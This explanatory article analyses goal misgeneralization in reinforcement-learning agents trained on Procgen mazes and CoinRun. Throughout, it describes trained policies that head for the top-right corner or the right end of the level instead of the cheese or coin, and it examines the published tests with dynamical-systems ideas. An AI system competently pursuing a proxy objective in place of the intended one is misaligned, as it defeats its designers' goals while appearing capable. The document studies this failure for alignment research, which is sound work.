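# Procgen maze and CoinRun policies that head for a corner or the end of the level instead of the goal object

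## The two games, the trained networks, and what an attractor means here

In a well-known experiment of the early 2020s, a neural network learned to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in or near the same corner during training. In many new mazes, the network steered the mouse past the cheese to that corner, even though it was empty. A companion experiment used a running and jumping game in which the player collects a coin. The coin was always at the far right end of the level during training, and when the researchers moved it, the player generally ran past it to the end. The mouse still found its way through unfamiliar mazes and the runner still dodged the hazards, but their runs often ended away from the reward.

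Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported both experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), first released in 2021. They describe the networks as pursuing the wrong goal. The behaviour can also be described without reference to goals. A trained network that no longer changes, playing a level with a fixed layout, is a dynamical system, meaning a rule that takes each state to the next. How many end states the system has, and which starting points lead to each, depends on details of the games and the training.

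### The two games

Both games come from Procgen, a suite of sixteen simple video games that *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced to measure how well a trained player handles levels it has never seen. A program generates each level, meaning one layout with its walls, start position and objects. At each step, the player receives a 64×64 colour image and chooses one of fifteen actions. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and any randomness in a run comes from the player.

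CoinRun is slightly older than the suite. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) designed it to test the same ability in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The player starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary saws, pacing enemies and chasms, all deadly. The only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin. In the original version, an episode (a single run) ended when the player took the coin, died, or reached 1,000 steps. An optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps. The view stays centred on the player.

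In the maze, which is a simpler game, a mouse looks for the only piece of cheese. Reaching it gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which analyzes one of Langosco's networks, reports that the fifteen actions have only five distinct effects in this game, which are moving in one of four directions or standing still. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and in the unmodified game the cheese is on a random square.

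The game generates each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with a grid of cells walled off from one another, goes through the walls in random order, and removes a wall only if the cells on either side aren't already connected. The finished maze connects every cell and contains no loops, so exactly one shortest route joins any two squares. Mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25. Smaller ones are padded with solid wall to fill a 25×25 grid, and the image shows the whole grid.

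A course project on the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, lists further regularities. The side lengths are always odd, and the bottom-left and top-right corners are always open. Counting from zero, squares with two even coordinates are always open and squares with two odd coordinates are always wall. The number of open squares follows from these rules and the absence of loops. The largest maze has 13×13 = 169 cells joined by 168 openings, so 337 of its 625 squares are open. The smallest maze has seven open squares.

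Because there is only one route between any two squares, the paths from the start to the cheese and to the top-right corner are the same until they split at a single square, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner.

### How Langosco and colleagues trained the networks

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by playing the game, without examples of correct moves. The training program adjusts the network's numerical weights so that actions followed by more reward from the game become more probable. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action for each image.

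Langosco and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that trains an actor, which is the policy, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the current state. If a stretch of play earns more reward than the critic estimated, PPO makes the actions in that stretch more probable, and if it earns less, PPO makes them less probable. PPO limits each adjustment to keep the new policy close to the old one. The actor and critic share most of the network and separate only near the output.

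Training discounted reward by 0.1 percent for each step of delay, so cheese 100 steps away was worth about 90 percent as much as cheese reached immediately. An ideal player would therefore take the shortest route through the maze and ignore straight-line distance. Training also included a small bonus for unpredictable actions, which discouraged the policy from putting all its probability on one action.

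The network is convolutional, meaning that its layers slide small filters over the image to pick out local patterns. Langosco and colleagues used an existing design called IMPALA, but left out its memory component and gave the network no earlier frames, so each choice of action depends only on the current image. The maze networks have 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. Training covered 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, an average of 2,000 steps per level.

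Training on that many levels should rule out the most common explanation of the failure, that the network memorized them. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they played new levels as well as familiar ones. Langosco's networks had ten times as many. The levels lacked variety in one respect, the position of the reward object (the coin or the cheese).

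For the maze, Langosco and colleagues trained several networks. Network *n* was trained on mazes with the cheese on a random open square of the top-right *n*×*n* block, so at *n* = 1 the cheese was in the corner. Mini and colleagues count fifteen networks, for *n* from 1 to 15, though the plot in the original paper shows a range of 1 to 16. Mini and colleagues mostly studied *n* = 5.

A small maze fits entirely inside the block, so under the stated rule the cheese in such a maze can be anywhere. If the twelve odd sizes from 3 to 25 are equally common, this applies to one in six training mazes at *n* = 5 and seven in twelve at *n* = 15. So for most of these networks, the corner predicted the cheese's location well during training, but not perfectly.

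### Goal misgeneralization and proxies

This failure is called goal misgeneralization, a term that Langosco and colleagues took from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*. A policy misgeneralizes its goal when, in conditions unlike those of training, it earns little reward because it still acts competently but in a way that fits some other reward. A mouse that blundered into walls in new mazes, or repeated one memorized sequence of turns, would show a failure of capability instead. The reward is not at fault, because reaching the cheese earned it in both training and testing, as the designers wanted.

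Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for this failure. The training levels must vary enough to teach skills that carry over to new levels, and there must be a proxy, a feature that coincides with reward in training but may not afterwards. The top-right corner is a proxy for the cheese, and the right-hand end of the level is a proxy for the coin. These conditions don't guarantee the failure, because a network trained with the coin always at the end could in principle have learned to follow the coin.

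The policy learns whichever of the two the network and the training method pick up most easily. A proxy may rest on simpler features than the real objective, or it may give more frequent feedback. In CoinRun, for example, moving right is useful at every step, while the coin matters only at the last. These differences help explain the outcome after the fact, but nobody could have used them to predict how far the cheese must move before the mouse stops going to it.

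The phrase "fits some other reward" is also a weak point in the definition, because many different rewards fit the same handful of runs. Inferring what the mouse is after from where it ends up takes further argument. The vocabulary of dynamical systems lets us describe where the mouse ends up without settling that question.

### A fixed policy in a fixed level is a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend on the present state alone. The maze networks produce one. Fix the walls and the cheese. The image then depends only on where the mouse is, and the action probabilities depend only on the image. The game does the rest without any randomness of its own. Mini and colleagues likewise write the network's internal activity as a function of the wall layout, the cheese position and the mouse position. (If the drawing of the mouse also shows which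 way it faces, the facing belongs to the state too; the argument here ignores that, as theirs does.)

Write π(*a* | *s*) for the probability that the policy chooses action *a* when the mouse is on square *s*. The probability of stepping from *s* to a neighbouring square *t* is

P(*s*, *t*) = sum of π(*a* | *s*) over all actions *a* that lead from *s* to *t*.

An action that runs into a wall leaves the mouse where it was and adds its probability to P(*s*, *s*). The policy and level form a closed loop because each action changes the state from which the game draws the next image. For the largest maze, P is a 337 by 337 table with nearly all entries zero. Anyone with the network can fill in the table by running it once per square, then calculate where runs end without playing any.

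In CoinRun, the state has to include more than the player's position, because what happens next also depends on how fast the player is moving and on where each enemy is and which way it is heading. The loop is still a Markov chain, because the policy has no memory, but the chain is far larger than the maze's and the policy receives only part of the state. In the original CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues noted that a player must know its own velocity to act optimally, so they painted the velocity into a corner of the image. The Procgen version dropped this display. Two CoinRun states can therefore look identical, and get the same action probabilities from the network, but lead to different places. This means that a map of the policy over positions alone, which is complete for the maze, is incomplete for CoinRun.

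### Attractors and basins

Here, an attractor is a small set of states that the closed loop reaches from many other states and then stays in or rarely leaves. The condition about staying matters because the cheese and the corner keep a run from leaving in different ways.

Reaching the cheese ends the episode. In Markov chain terms, that state is absorbing, meaning that a run that enters it never leaves, whatever the policy would have done next. Reaching the coin and dying in CoinRun are absorbing for the same reason. The empty corner is not absorbing, because the episode continues after the mouse arrives, and the mouse stays only as long as the network keeps choosing actions that hold it there.

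Taken strictly, this means the corner is not an end state. A policy of this kind gives every action some probability, however small, and every open square connects to the cheese, so the mouse always has some chance of reaching the cheese and is certain to reach it given unlimited time. The corner can count as an attractor only relative to a given span of time.

The mouse can stay near the corner for a very long time. Suppose a corridor leads into the corner, and on each of its squares the policy steps towards the corner with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. In the corner, the favoured action pushes against the wall, so the mouse stays where it is. Starting there, the mouse needs on average 10 steps to get one square away, 110 to get two squares away, 1,020 to get three and 9,220 to get four. RandomMazes, an earlier maze game by Cobbe and colleagues, ended its episodes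 after 500 steps. Under a limit of that order, a moderate preference repeated over a few squares will almost always keep the mouse near the corner until the episode ends.

The basin of an attractor is the set of states in one level from which a run is more likely to end in that attractor than in any other. With two attractors, cheese and corner, one can calculate the basins from the table of step probabilities. Let *h*(*s*) be the probability that a mouse starting on *s* reaches the cheese before the corner. Then *h* is 1 at the cheese and 0 at the corner, and on every other square it is the average of *h* over the possible next squares, weighted by their probabilities:

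*h*(*s*) = sum of P(*s*, *t*) · *h*(*t*) over all squares *t*.

The basin of the cheese consists of the squares where *h* is above one half.

Because the maze has no loops, only one path joins the cheese to the corner, and every other square is in a side branch off that path. A mouse in a side branch must pass through the branch's junction with the path to reach either attractor, so *h* has the same value throughout the branch as at the junction. Along the path, *h* can only rise from corner to cheese, since a mouse further back has to pass through the squares ahead. The two basins therefore meet at a single point on the path. The usual start, at the bottom left, is also in a side branch, and its junction is the decision square. Runs from these two squares have the same chance of ending at the cheese, which is a good reason to study behaviour at the decision square.

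This argument assumes that nothing else in the maze holds the mouse for long and that time does not run out first. Neither is guaranteed. Mini and colleagues show mazes in which the mouse settles well short of the corner, and the course project mentions very rare runs in which it gets stuck in an unexpected part of the maze. Such places would be further attractors with their own basins. If the mouse always takes the most probable action in a maze without loops, it must eventually either stand still on one square or step back and forth between two neighbouring ones.

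### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) builds a general definition of optimization on the same ideas. An optimizing system tends to move into one of a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. It must still tend towards the same target set when something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes, even after a push. So is a program that approximates the square root of two by repeated correction, because it still arrives at the same answer if someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through. Flint equates optimizing systems with systems that have attractors, a term from dynamical systems theory.

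The definition covers the whole system and does not require a separate agent inside it, which suits a closed loop of policy and level. Systems can meet it to different degrees, depending on how many kinds of disturbance they withstand and how large those disturbances can be. A self-driving car may recover from being moved elsewhere on the road but fail if someone alters its computer's memory. Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give the system a different target. Altering a few memory registers could do this to a robot that carries a vase to a certain spot, but no tiny change would do it to the ball in the valley.

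Two features of the definition affect how it applies to the mazes, whether or not the trained policies satisfy it. First, a target set may have several members, and a disturbance may send the system from one to another, as with a ball in a valley that has two hollows. The cheese and the corner could therefore belong to one target set, and the definition does not specify whether to count them as one target or two. Second, placing the mouse on another square in a fixed maze is the same as starting a new run there, because the policy has no memory of earlier squares. Displacing the mouse therefore tests only the extent of the basin. Moving a wall, moving the cheese or changing the network's weights is a different kind of disturbance because it replaces the chain with another one.

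### Which squares, and which levels

Two questions about where the mouse ends up are easily confused. The first is which starting squares in a single level, with its walls and cheese fixed, lead to the cheese and which lead to the corner. The answer is a map of the level divided into basins. The second is in which levels a run from the usual start, at the bottom left, ends at the cheese. Answering that means sorting levels by cheese position and wall layout.

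Answering the second question helps little in answering the first, because each level shows only which basin contains its start square. A policy that goes to the corner from the bottom left in every maze could have a cheese basin of five squares in each maze, or a hundred and fifty. Moving the cheese doesn't test the same thing as moving the mouse. The image shows the cheese wherever the mouse stands, so moving the cheese changes the network's input on every square and can change its output on every square. In Flint's picture, moving the cheese reshapes the valley, while moving the mouse places the ball at another point in the same valley.

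The published test runs of these networks are mostly relevant to the second question. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and the cheese but left the player's start where the game puts it. Shah and colleagues also changed the coin, and their CoinRun player starts at the leftmost end by default. Mini and colleagues started the mouse at the bottom left in thousands of different mazes. Langosco and colleagues did use random starts in one experiment, on a 20×20 grid, but they generated the paths by fixed rules, without a trained network. Answering the first question requires the action probabilities on every square of a level, which Mini and colleagues also computed for individual mazes.

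## CoinRun tests: moving the coin and removing the end wall

In CoinRun, an agent heading for the right-hand end of the level has to pass the coin wherever it lies, and touching the coin ends the episode with full reward. Many runs will therefore end at the coin even if nothing in the policy responds to coins, so a count of coins collected means little until we know how many the same agent would have collected by accident. Accidental success is less likely in the maze, where the cheese often sits down a side branch that a mouse heading for the corner never enters.

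### The coin at a random place

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun, then ran it in levels with the coin at a random but reachable place. Their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is the first version of the Langosco paper. They counted a run as a failure of capability if the player died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end of the level. They counted it as a failure of objective, which the later version calls goal misgeneralization, if the player missed the coin and carried on to the end. In the remaining runs, the player took the coin. The player sometimes ran into the coin, apparently by accident, but it often missed the coin and finished at the far right.

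The agent kept its skills in these levels. By contrast, Langosco and colleagues showed a CoinRun agent that loses its skills when they change the contrast of its images. That agent also fails, but it doesn't appear to be pursuing any goal.

The "died or stuck" category combines two different kinds of ending. Death is an absorbing state under the game's rules, but a stuck player, like a mouse in the empty corner of a maze, stays put only as long as the policy keeps it there. Getting stuck therefore depends on both the policy and the level.

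### Counting accidents with an invisible coin

In the 2022 version, Langosco and colleagues added a baseline that estimates how often the agent gets the coin by accident. They made the coin invisible, so the agent couldn't respond to it and got it only by happening to run into it. The agent missed the coin slightly less often when it was visible.

Without such a baseline, someone who sees the player finish at the coin in most levels may wrongly conclude that it is pursuing the coin, and someone who has seen only videos of missed coins may wrongly expect it to miss nearly every time. Short retellings encourage the second mistake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, describes an agent that ignores a moved coin and goes to the end of the level "regardless". This describes the policy's tendency fairly but is a poor guide to where the runs end. In the largest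 measurement, which used 50,000 levels, a trained agent took the coin more often than not.

The player often reaches the coin by accident, partly because of how the coin is placed. In DeepMind's version of the test, the program picks a distance along the level and drops the coin there until it lands on something solid, so it rests on a surface where the player may well run. The player is most likely to miss the coin where the ground requires a jump. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows one such case, in which the player jumps off a ledge and over the coin.

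A level with a moved coin is a distinguishing level only if pursuing the proxy earns clearly less reward than pursuing the coin. If the coin lies on flat ground in the player's way, both earn nearly the same reward. Averaging over random coin positions mixes such levels with others in which the player almost always jumps over the coin, which weakens the contrast the test is meant to reveal.

### DeepMind's replication

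In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and other DeepMind researchers replicated the experiment with a very different agent. They used a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and nearly 100 million levels, about a thousand times as many as Langosco's team. They also gave the network a memory, so its actions could depend on earlier images as well as the current one. They trained ten copies from different random starting weights, kept the best-scoring version of each, and tested each of these on 1,000 episodes.

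When these agents were trained with the coin always at the end of the level, they failed in the same way. They typically ran past a coin placed in the middle of the level and scored poorly. When the researchers made the coin invisible, the average reward barely changed, which suggests that the agents collected coins only when they happened to run into them.

The replication shows that the failure doesn't depend on PPO, a shortage of levels, or the lack of memory in Langosco's network, which the original experiment had left open as possible explanations. Adding memory does complicate the dynamical description, because the next action also depends on what the network has stored. The state of the closed loop therefore has to include the memory's contents as well as the game state.

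The "nearly identical" results also rule out only a strong attraction to the coin, not a very weak one. Even with 10,000 independent episodes, a success rate near one half would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, and episodes that share a trained network aren't fully independent.

### A trained agent against a rightward script

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on as many levels and for as many steps as Langosco's team had, then tested it on 50,000 new levels with random coin positions. The agent took the coin in 59.13 percent of them. They used a different baseline, a script with no trained network that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. The script took the coin in 55.50 percent.

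These numbers aren't directly comparable with the miss rates in the Langosco paper, because the single success rate doesn't distinguish runs where the player missed the coin from runs where the player died or got stuck. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores differ considerably from Langosco's. One of the Langosco authors confirmed to them that the two teams had used different baselines, and considered the new scoring method reasonable.

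The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in which levels were sampled. If the script also played 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.31 points, so the gap is more than eleven times as large. But the gap comes from one trained agent, and another training run might produce a different one.

It is less clear what the gap means, because the trained agent, unlike the script, can see both the coin and everything that might kill it. Armstrong and colleagues consider it plausible that the agent's whole advantage comes from avoiding monsters and lava and from not getting stuck. An agent that survives longer passes more coins and so runs into more of them.

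The gap in success rates between the trained agent and the script does not by itself show which is better at touching the coins it passes. If a run succeeds when the player gets as far as the coin and then touches it in passing, the success rate is the probability of getting that far multiplied by the probability of then touching the coin. For illustration, if the trained agent got as far as the coin in 95 percent of levels and the script in 75 percent, the trained agent would have to touch 62 percent of the coins it passes, and the script 74 percent, to match the measured success rates. The trained agent would then be worse at touching coins, even though it collects more of them. If both got as far as the coin equally often, the same gap would mean that the trained agent touches slightly more of the coins it passes.

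The actual survival rates of the trained agent and the script are probably far apart. Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun so that training on enough levels produces a nearly optimal policy for all levels, while the script jumps regardless of what is ahead. The trained agent could therefore score higher whether it is weakly drawn to the coin, indifferent to it, or even slightly inclined to pass over it.

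The invisible-coin baseline avoids most of this problem, because the same network plays with and without a visible coin and has the same skill at staying alive in both. Its training also included images without a coin, since the view follows the player and the coin was out of sight for much of a long level.

The slightly lower miss rate in the Langosco paper is hard to interpret. A miss is a run that reaches the end without the coin, so the rate can fall because the player takes more coins or because it dies or gets stuck more often. A coin in an unfamiliar place might cause either. DeepMind's comparison doesn't have this ambiguity because it uses average reward, which depends only on how often the player takes the coin. It found almost no difference. The best reading of the three results is that the coin attracts the player only weakly, if at all.

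A more direct test would pause the game and compare the action probabilities the network gives for the same image with and without the coin. A consistent shift towards the coin would show that it influences the policy, even if it rarely changed the outcome of a run.

### Does the network register the coin at all?

A policy might run past the coin because the network doesn't detect it, or because the network detects it but the choice of action doesn't depend on it. Trinh and colleagues found evidence for the first explanation while studying whether an agent in an unfamiliar situation could ask for help in time. They trained one agent with PPO on ordinary CoinRun and a second, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent then played levels with randomly placed coins, and the expert chose the action whenever the first agent's action probabilities were uncertain enough.

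The first agent rarely asked for help at a coin in the middle of the level. If the coin affected its choice of action, one would expect some sign of it in those probabilities. The agent asked most often at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, presumably because it brought in the expert earlier in the level.

The researchers then trained two helper networks on the test levels. At each step, a helper selected either the first agent's action or the expert's. The helper that received the game image selected the expert's action in 11.4 percent of steps with a coin present and never when the coin was absent. The other received only the activations in the first agent's second-to-last layer. It selected the expert's action in 6.1 percent of steps with a coin and 13.4 percent without one, and it seemed to respond to ledges. Trinh and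 colleagues conclude that the first agent's internal activity doesn't represent the coin.

Training gave the second helper a strong incentive to use any trace of the coin in those activations, so its failure to do so is informative. But it was also trained with PPO, and many of the coins in its training levels lay on ledges. It may have learned to use ledges as an easy proxy and ignored a faint signal from the coin, which is the same kind of failure the experiment was designed to study. The result shows that information about the coin is hard to recover from that layer, though some trace of it may remain.

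### What happens when the wall lets the player through

If the coin has little effect on the policy, something else must explain the runs to the end of the level. Throughout training, three things coincided at the end of the level: the coin's usual position, the end wall, and the furthest point a player could reach by moving right. Moving only the coin can't show which of these the policy heads for, because heading for any of them produces the same run.

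Armstrong and colleagues describe the CoinRun agent as maximizing a reward for first getting to the right of the level, so the reward is for reaching a place. Koch and colleagues also mention reaching the far right end, but they classify the failure as an "action space proxy", meaning that the policy follows a simple pattern of actions, moving right, instead of heading for an object in the image. They suggest that training favoured this policy because it is simple to describe in terms of actions.

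Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the policy would stop the player at the coin's old position or beside the wall. The player passed through the wall in all 114 cases, so the policy did neither. If the cases are independent, a policy that stopped more than 2.6 percent of the time would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing this result.

The test is strong evidence that the policy itself does not hold the player at the end, but weaker evidence about what draws the player there. In training, the episode ended when the player touched the coin, so the policy got little practice at what to do after arriving. It could respond to the sight of the wall from a distance yet never have learned to stop, and so might keep running past the end. Mirrored levels, with the player starting at the right and the wall at the left, would better distinguish a policy that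 responds to the wall from one that only moves right, because only the first should go left.

The simpler explanation is still that the policy learned to move right. For most of a level, the player can see neither the wall nor the coin, but it has to keep moving right to earn any reward. A policy that needed to see the wall would have had no cue to follow for much of its training.

### The critic responds to the wall

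The wall does affect the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward while the actor chooses actions. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with and without a coin, on a sample of 950, and made attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the network's output.

Each map shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the critic's estimate. The values were averaged over the colours, scaled by the map's largest value, and blurred. In both training and test levels, the end wall stood out strongly, while the coin, enemies and saws did so only occasionally.

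Such maps are easy to overinterpret. The researchers found the sign of the effect unreliable, since a deadly saw sometimes appeared to raise the estimate, so they relied only on the size of the effect. They conclude that the wall appears to matter more than the coin, though the coin may also matter somewhat. The maps also measure the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, which is different from the effect of removing the whole object, and an object can have a large effect on the estimate without showing up strongly in the map.

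The same team followed the critic's estimate through a complete run with a moved coin. The estimate may have risen a little at the coin, but it rose far more when the player was about to reach the right-hand wall. This is only one run, but it agrees with the maps.

The critic gives high estimates near the end wall, but the actor takes the player straight through the wall when it can. If the actor were choosing actions to keep the critic's estimate high, the player should stay at the wall.

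PPO does not prevent this mismatch, because after training the actor chooses actions without using the critic's output. The actor and critic could also rely on different features and still perform well in training. The critic estimates how near the reward is, and the end wall was a good predictor of that because the coin was always beside it in training. The actor chooses the next action, which hardly depends on the distance to the end, since moving right is almost always correct.

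A trained agent's internal estimates can be misleading evidence of its goal. The critic's output alone would suggest that the agent is trying to reach the wall, but the 114 runs show that the policy doesn't stop there. The maps describe only the critic, so they can't explain why the actor moves right.

### The level decides where a rightward run ends

If the policy only moves right, where a run stops depends on the level. For example, a player might step right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1 at every position. If a wall closes the level, the player soon reaches it, then spends about 89 percent of its time directly against it and more than 99 percent within two steps of it. Without the wall, the same player moves right by an average of 0.8 steps per turn, so after 1,000 turns it is about 800 steps further on and has not settled anywhere. If the wall is moved, the player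 stays near its new position instead.

In this model, the agent ends up at the end wall because the wall stops it, and the policy contains no information about where the wall is. Saying that the agent "goes to the end of the level" correctly predicts its runs in ordinary levels, but fails in the permeable-wall test, where the end no longer stops the player.

Armstrong and colleagues show their standard agent jumping over the coin, reaching the right-hand wall, and then continuing to jump against it, with the coin still visible behind it at the bottom of the image. In the same level, an agent they had trained further to go for the coin turns back and takes it, so the layout doesn't force the standard agent to stay at the wall. It stays because of both the wall and its own choice of actions.

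This attractor is a cycle of states in which the player jumps, hits the wall, falls, and lands almost where it began. A policy without memory, like Langosco's, receives nearly the same image each time and so gives nearly the same action probabilities. Because it keeps no record of earlier jumps, their failure doesn't make another jump less likely. DeepMind's agents had a memory that could have recorded these failures, but in videos of their runs, the player still goes to the end without the coin, and the episode runs out of time with no reward.

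Trinh and colleagues found that the policy is uncertain at the wall, so it sometimes moves left. They suggest that the agent may be detecting that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending as expected. A plainer explanation is that the player rarely spent more than a moment at the wall during training, so training did little to shape the policy there. In either case, a few random moves to the left would seldom keep the player away from the wall, because the policy moves it right again as soon as it gets back to more familiar ground.

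The agent can also get stuck before it reaches the right-hand wall, without the run ending. In another level that Armstrong and colleagues describe, the standard agent stays to the left of a group of monsters, well short of the end, and never gets past them. A rightward policy can get stuck at each barrier it fails to pass, so the number of stopping places varies from level to level.

The coin adds an absorbing state, since touching it ends the episode. Its basin, the set of states from which the policy reaches it, is unusually lopsided because it lies almost entirely to the coin's left. A player that starts to the right of the coin will almost never come back to it under a rightward policy, and ends up at the wall or some other barrier instead. If the player starts to the left, the outcome depends on whether it survives as far as the coin and whether it runs into the coin or jumps over it.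 The player only has to be at the right height when it gets there, whereas the mouse in the maze has to turn off its route to the corner to reach most pieces of cheese.

This also limits what we can infer about basins from the 59.13 percent, which is an average over levels. The player might take the coin almost every time in some levels and almost never in others, in which case the start would lie in the coin's basin in about three-fifths of the levels. Or it might have about a 59 percent chance of taking the coin in every level, in which case the start would lie in the coin's basin in all of them. Repeated runs in the same level would distinguish these cases, because only the policy's random choice of actions would differ between runs.

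## Maze tests: where the policy moves from every square

### The original maze test

In the original maze test, Langosco and colleagues trained a network on mazes with the cheese always in the top-right corner, then ran it in new mazes with the cheese on a random square. They report that the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, but they don't say how often it got there.

Mini and colleagues later examined all the networks in the series from Langosco's team, including the one trained with the cheese fixed in the corner. That network did not move toward cheese placed anywhere outside the top-right 5×5 squares.

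Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the test as a simpler grid game, with the top-left corner in place of the top-right. They ran each trained policy in 256 levels with the cheese placed at random. One score counted cheese, and a second gave a point the first time the mouse reached the corner, though no policy had received points for that in training. Policies from standard training that scored badly on cheese scored well on reaching the corner, so they could still find their way through new mazes.

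A mouse scores a point when it first reaches the corner, even if it doesn't stay there. If it then leaves and finds the cheese, it scores a point for that too. To call the corner an attractor, we also need to know what the mouse does after it gets there.

The mouse can also reach the cheese by accident, especially in small mazes. A 3×3 maze has seven open squares, and the route from the start to the top-right corner always covers four of the six squares other than the start. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of those six, a mouse that ignores it and heads for the corner still finds it two-thirds of the time. In bigger mazes, the route covers a smaller share of the open squares, so accidental success is rarer.

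For this reason, Mini and colleagues discarded mazes where the cheese lies on the way to the corner, which have no decision square, and mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. Of 10,000 random mazes, 5,239 remained. The rest are of little use for testing whether the mouse prefers the cheese or the corner.

### A network that sometimes takes the cheese

Most later work uses the *n* = 5 network, trained with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 block. Heatmaps by Monte M, who worked on the project, show that the mouse almost always finds the cheese in new mazes when it is in that block. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes takes it and sometimes goes to the corner region instead.

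How often the policy reaches the cheese depends heavily on which mazes are tested. It succeeded in 71.4 percent of the 5,239 mazes that Mini and colleagues kept, with one run in each. The course project *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes of size 15×15, and the policy reached it in about 40 percent. In 25×25 mazes with the cheese in that corner, the success rate was extremely low. All three results come from the same network, so no single percentage describes how strongly it is drawn to cheese. Features of the maze, such as the distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, help predict the outcome.

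Single runs can also mislead because the policy chooses its actions at random. A run that ends in the corner may be typical of its maze, or it may be an outcome that happens only one time in ten. Mini and colleagues found sampled runs noisy and had trouble keeping track of what the mouse had done in which part of a maze, so they looked for a way to see the policy's behaviour in a whole maze at once.

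### How to draw an action map

The researchers fixed the walls and the cheese, put the mouse on each open square in turn, and ran the network once on each image. Seven of the network's fifteen outputs leave the mouse where it is. Two of the four directions have three outputs each, and the other two have one each. Adding together the probabilities of outputs with the same effect gives the probability of staying put or moving in each direction from every open square.

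On each square *s*, they then drew an arrow with these components:

*x* = π(right | *s*) − π(left | *s*)

*y* = π(up | *s*) − π(down | *s*)

Suppose the policy moves right with probability 0.7, left with 0.1, up with 0.03 and down with 0.07, and otherwise stands still. The arrow has components 0.6 and −0.04, so it points almost directly right. An arrow of length 1 along a corridor means the policy is certain to choose that direction.

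Mapping the largest maze takes 337 runs of the network, fewer than a single 500-step game, and the map contains no sampling noise. Because the network has no memory, the map applies whether the mouse walked to a square or started there.

The policy may not behave sensibly on every square. In training, the mouse always started at the bottom left, and as the network improved, the mouse would have spent less time in side branches far from its route to the cheese. The network had little recent practice on those squares, so the arrows there show how it extrapolates.

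Mini and colleagues chose the mazes for the published maps because they were interesting and small enough to read, rather than at random. They warn that this selection gives a somewhat slanted picture, because the mouse goes to the cheese in many test mazes and they wanted to show competent pursuit of both the cheese and the corner. The maps are good evidence that certain patterns occur, but they can't show how common those patterns are.

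### What a map reveals about basins

In one map, which Mini and colleagues use to introduce the method, the arrows near the cheese lead to it. Everywhere else, they lead along a path towards the top right but stop short of the corner. Runs from the usual start would show which of these two basins contains the start, but not where the boundary between them lies.

A more striking case is the maze with seed 59,195. (A seed is the number the game uses to generate a level, so the same seed always gives the same maze.) Mini and colleagues point out that a mouse only three squares above the cheese in this maze goes to the top-right corner, even though the cheese is in full view and the mouse is able to navigate.

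A mouse further back on the route can't have a better chance of reaching the cheese than one on this square, so the basin of the cheese must end somewhere between this square and the cheese. The route may be longer than three steps, since the cheese may be three squares away in a straight line with walls in between.

If the mouse always takes the policy's most probable action, a map can also be used to count end states. A divide is a boundary between two neighbouring open squares that the mouse doesn't cross from either side. In a maze without loops, the number of end states is one more than the number of divides.

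To see why, cut the maze at every divide. This leaves separate pieces that the mouse never leaves. A piece with *k* squares has *k* − 1 connections between neighbours, and the mouse crosses each of them from at least one side. But there are *k* squares, each with one action, so there is one action too many. Either the mouse stands still on exactly one square of the piece, or it steps back and forth between exactly one pair of neighbours. In both cases, the piece has one end state. (The cheese square counts as a square where the mouse stands still, because the episode ends there.)

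A map with one divide therefore has two end states, and a second divide adds a third. This count is only a first approximation for the real policy, which samples its actions at random. If two neighbouring squares send the mouse towards each other with probability 0.51 and away with 0.49, they count as an end state under the rule, but the mouse would soon wander off. The random policy requires calculating *h*(*s*), the chance of reaching the cheese before the corner, from the full table of probabilities.

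Mini and colleagues also made a map that colours each square by how readily the mouse goes there from the start. For each square, they multiplied the probabilities of the actions along the direct path from the start, then took the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of steps. This gives a typical probability per step, which they call the normalized path probability. For the unmodified policy, it is higher on squares close to the path from the bottom left to the top right.

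These values don't measure the mouse's chance of arriving. If every step on a 100-step path has probability 0.9, the normalized value is 0.9, but the chance of walking the path without a wrong step is about 0.00003. The chance of eventually arriving is much higher, because a mouse that takes a wrong step can come back. The map is also calculated from the usual start, so it doesn't show the basins.

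### Moving the cheese instead of the mouse

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the complementary map by keeping the walls and the mouse's start fixed and moving the cheese through 122 positions. For each position, they sampled 512 steps of play and coloured the square by the average reward. Each square therefore represents a different level, with the cheese in that square.

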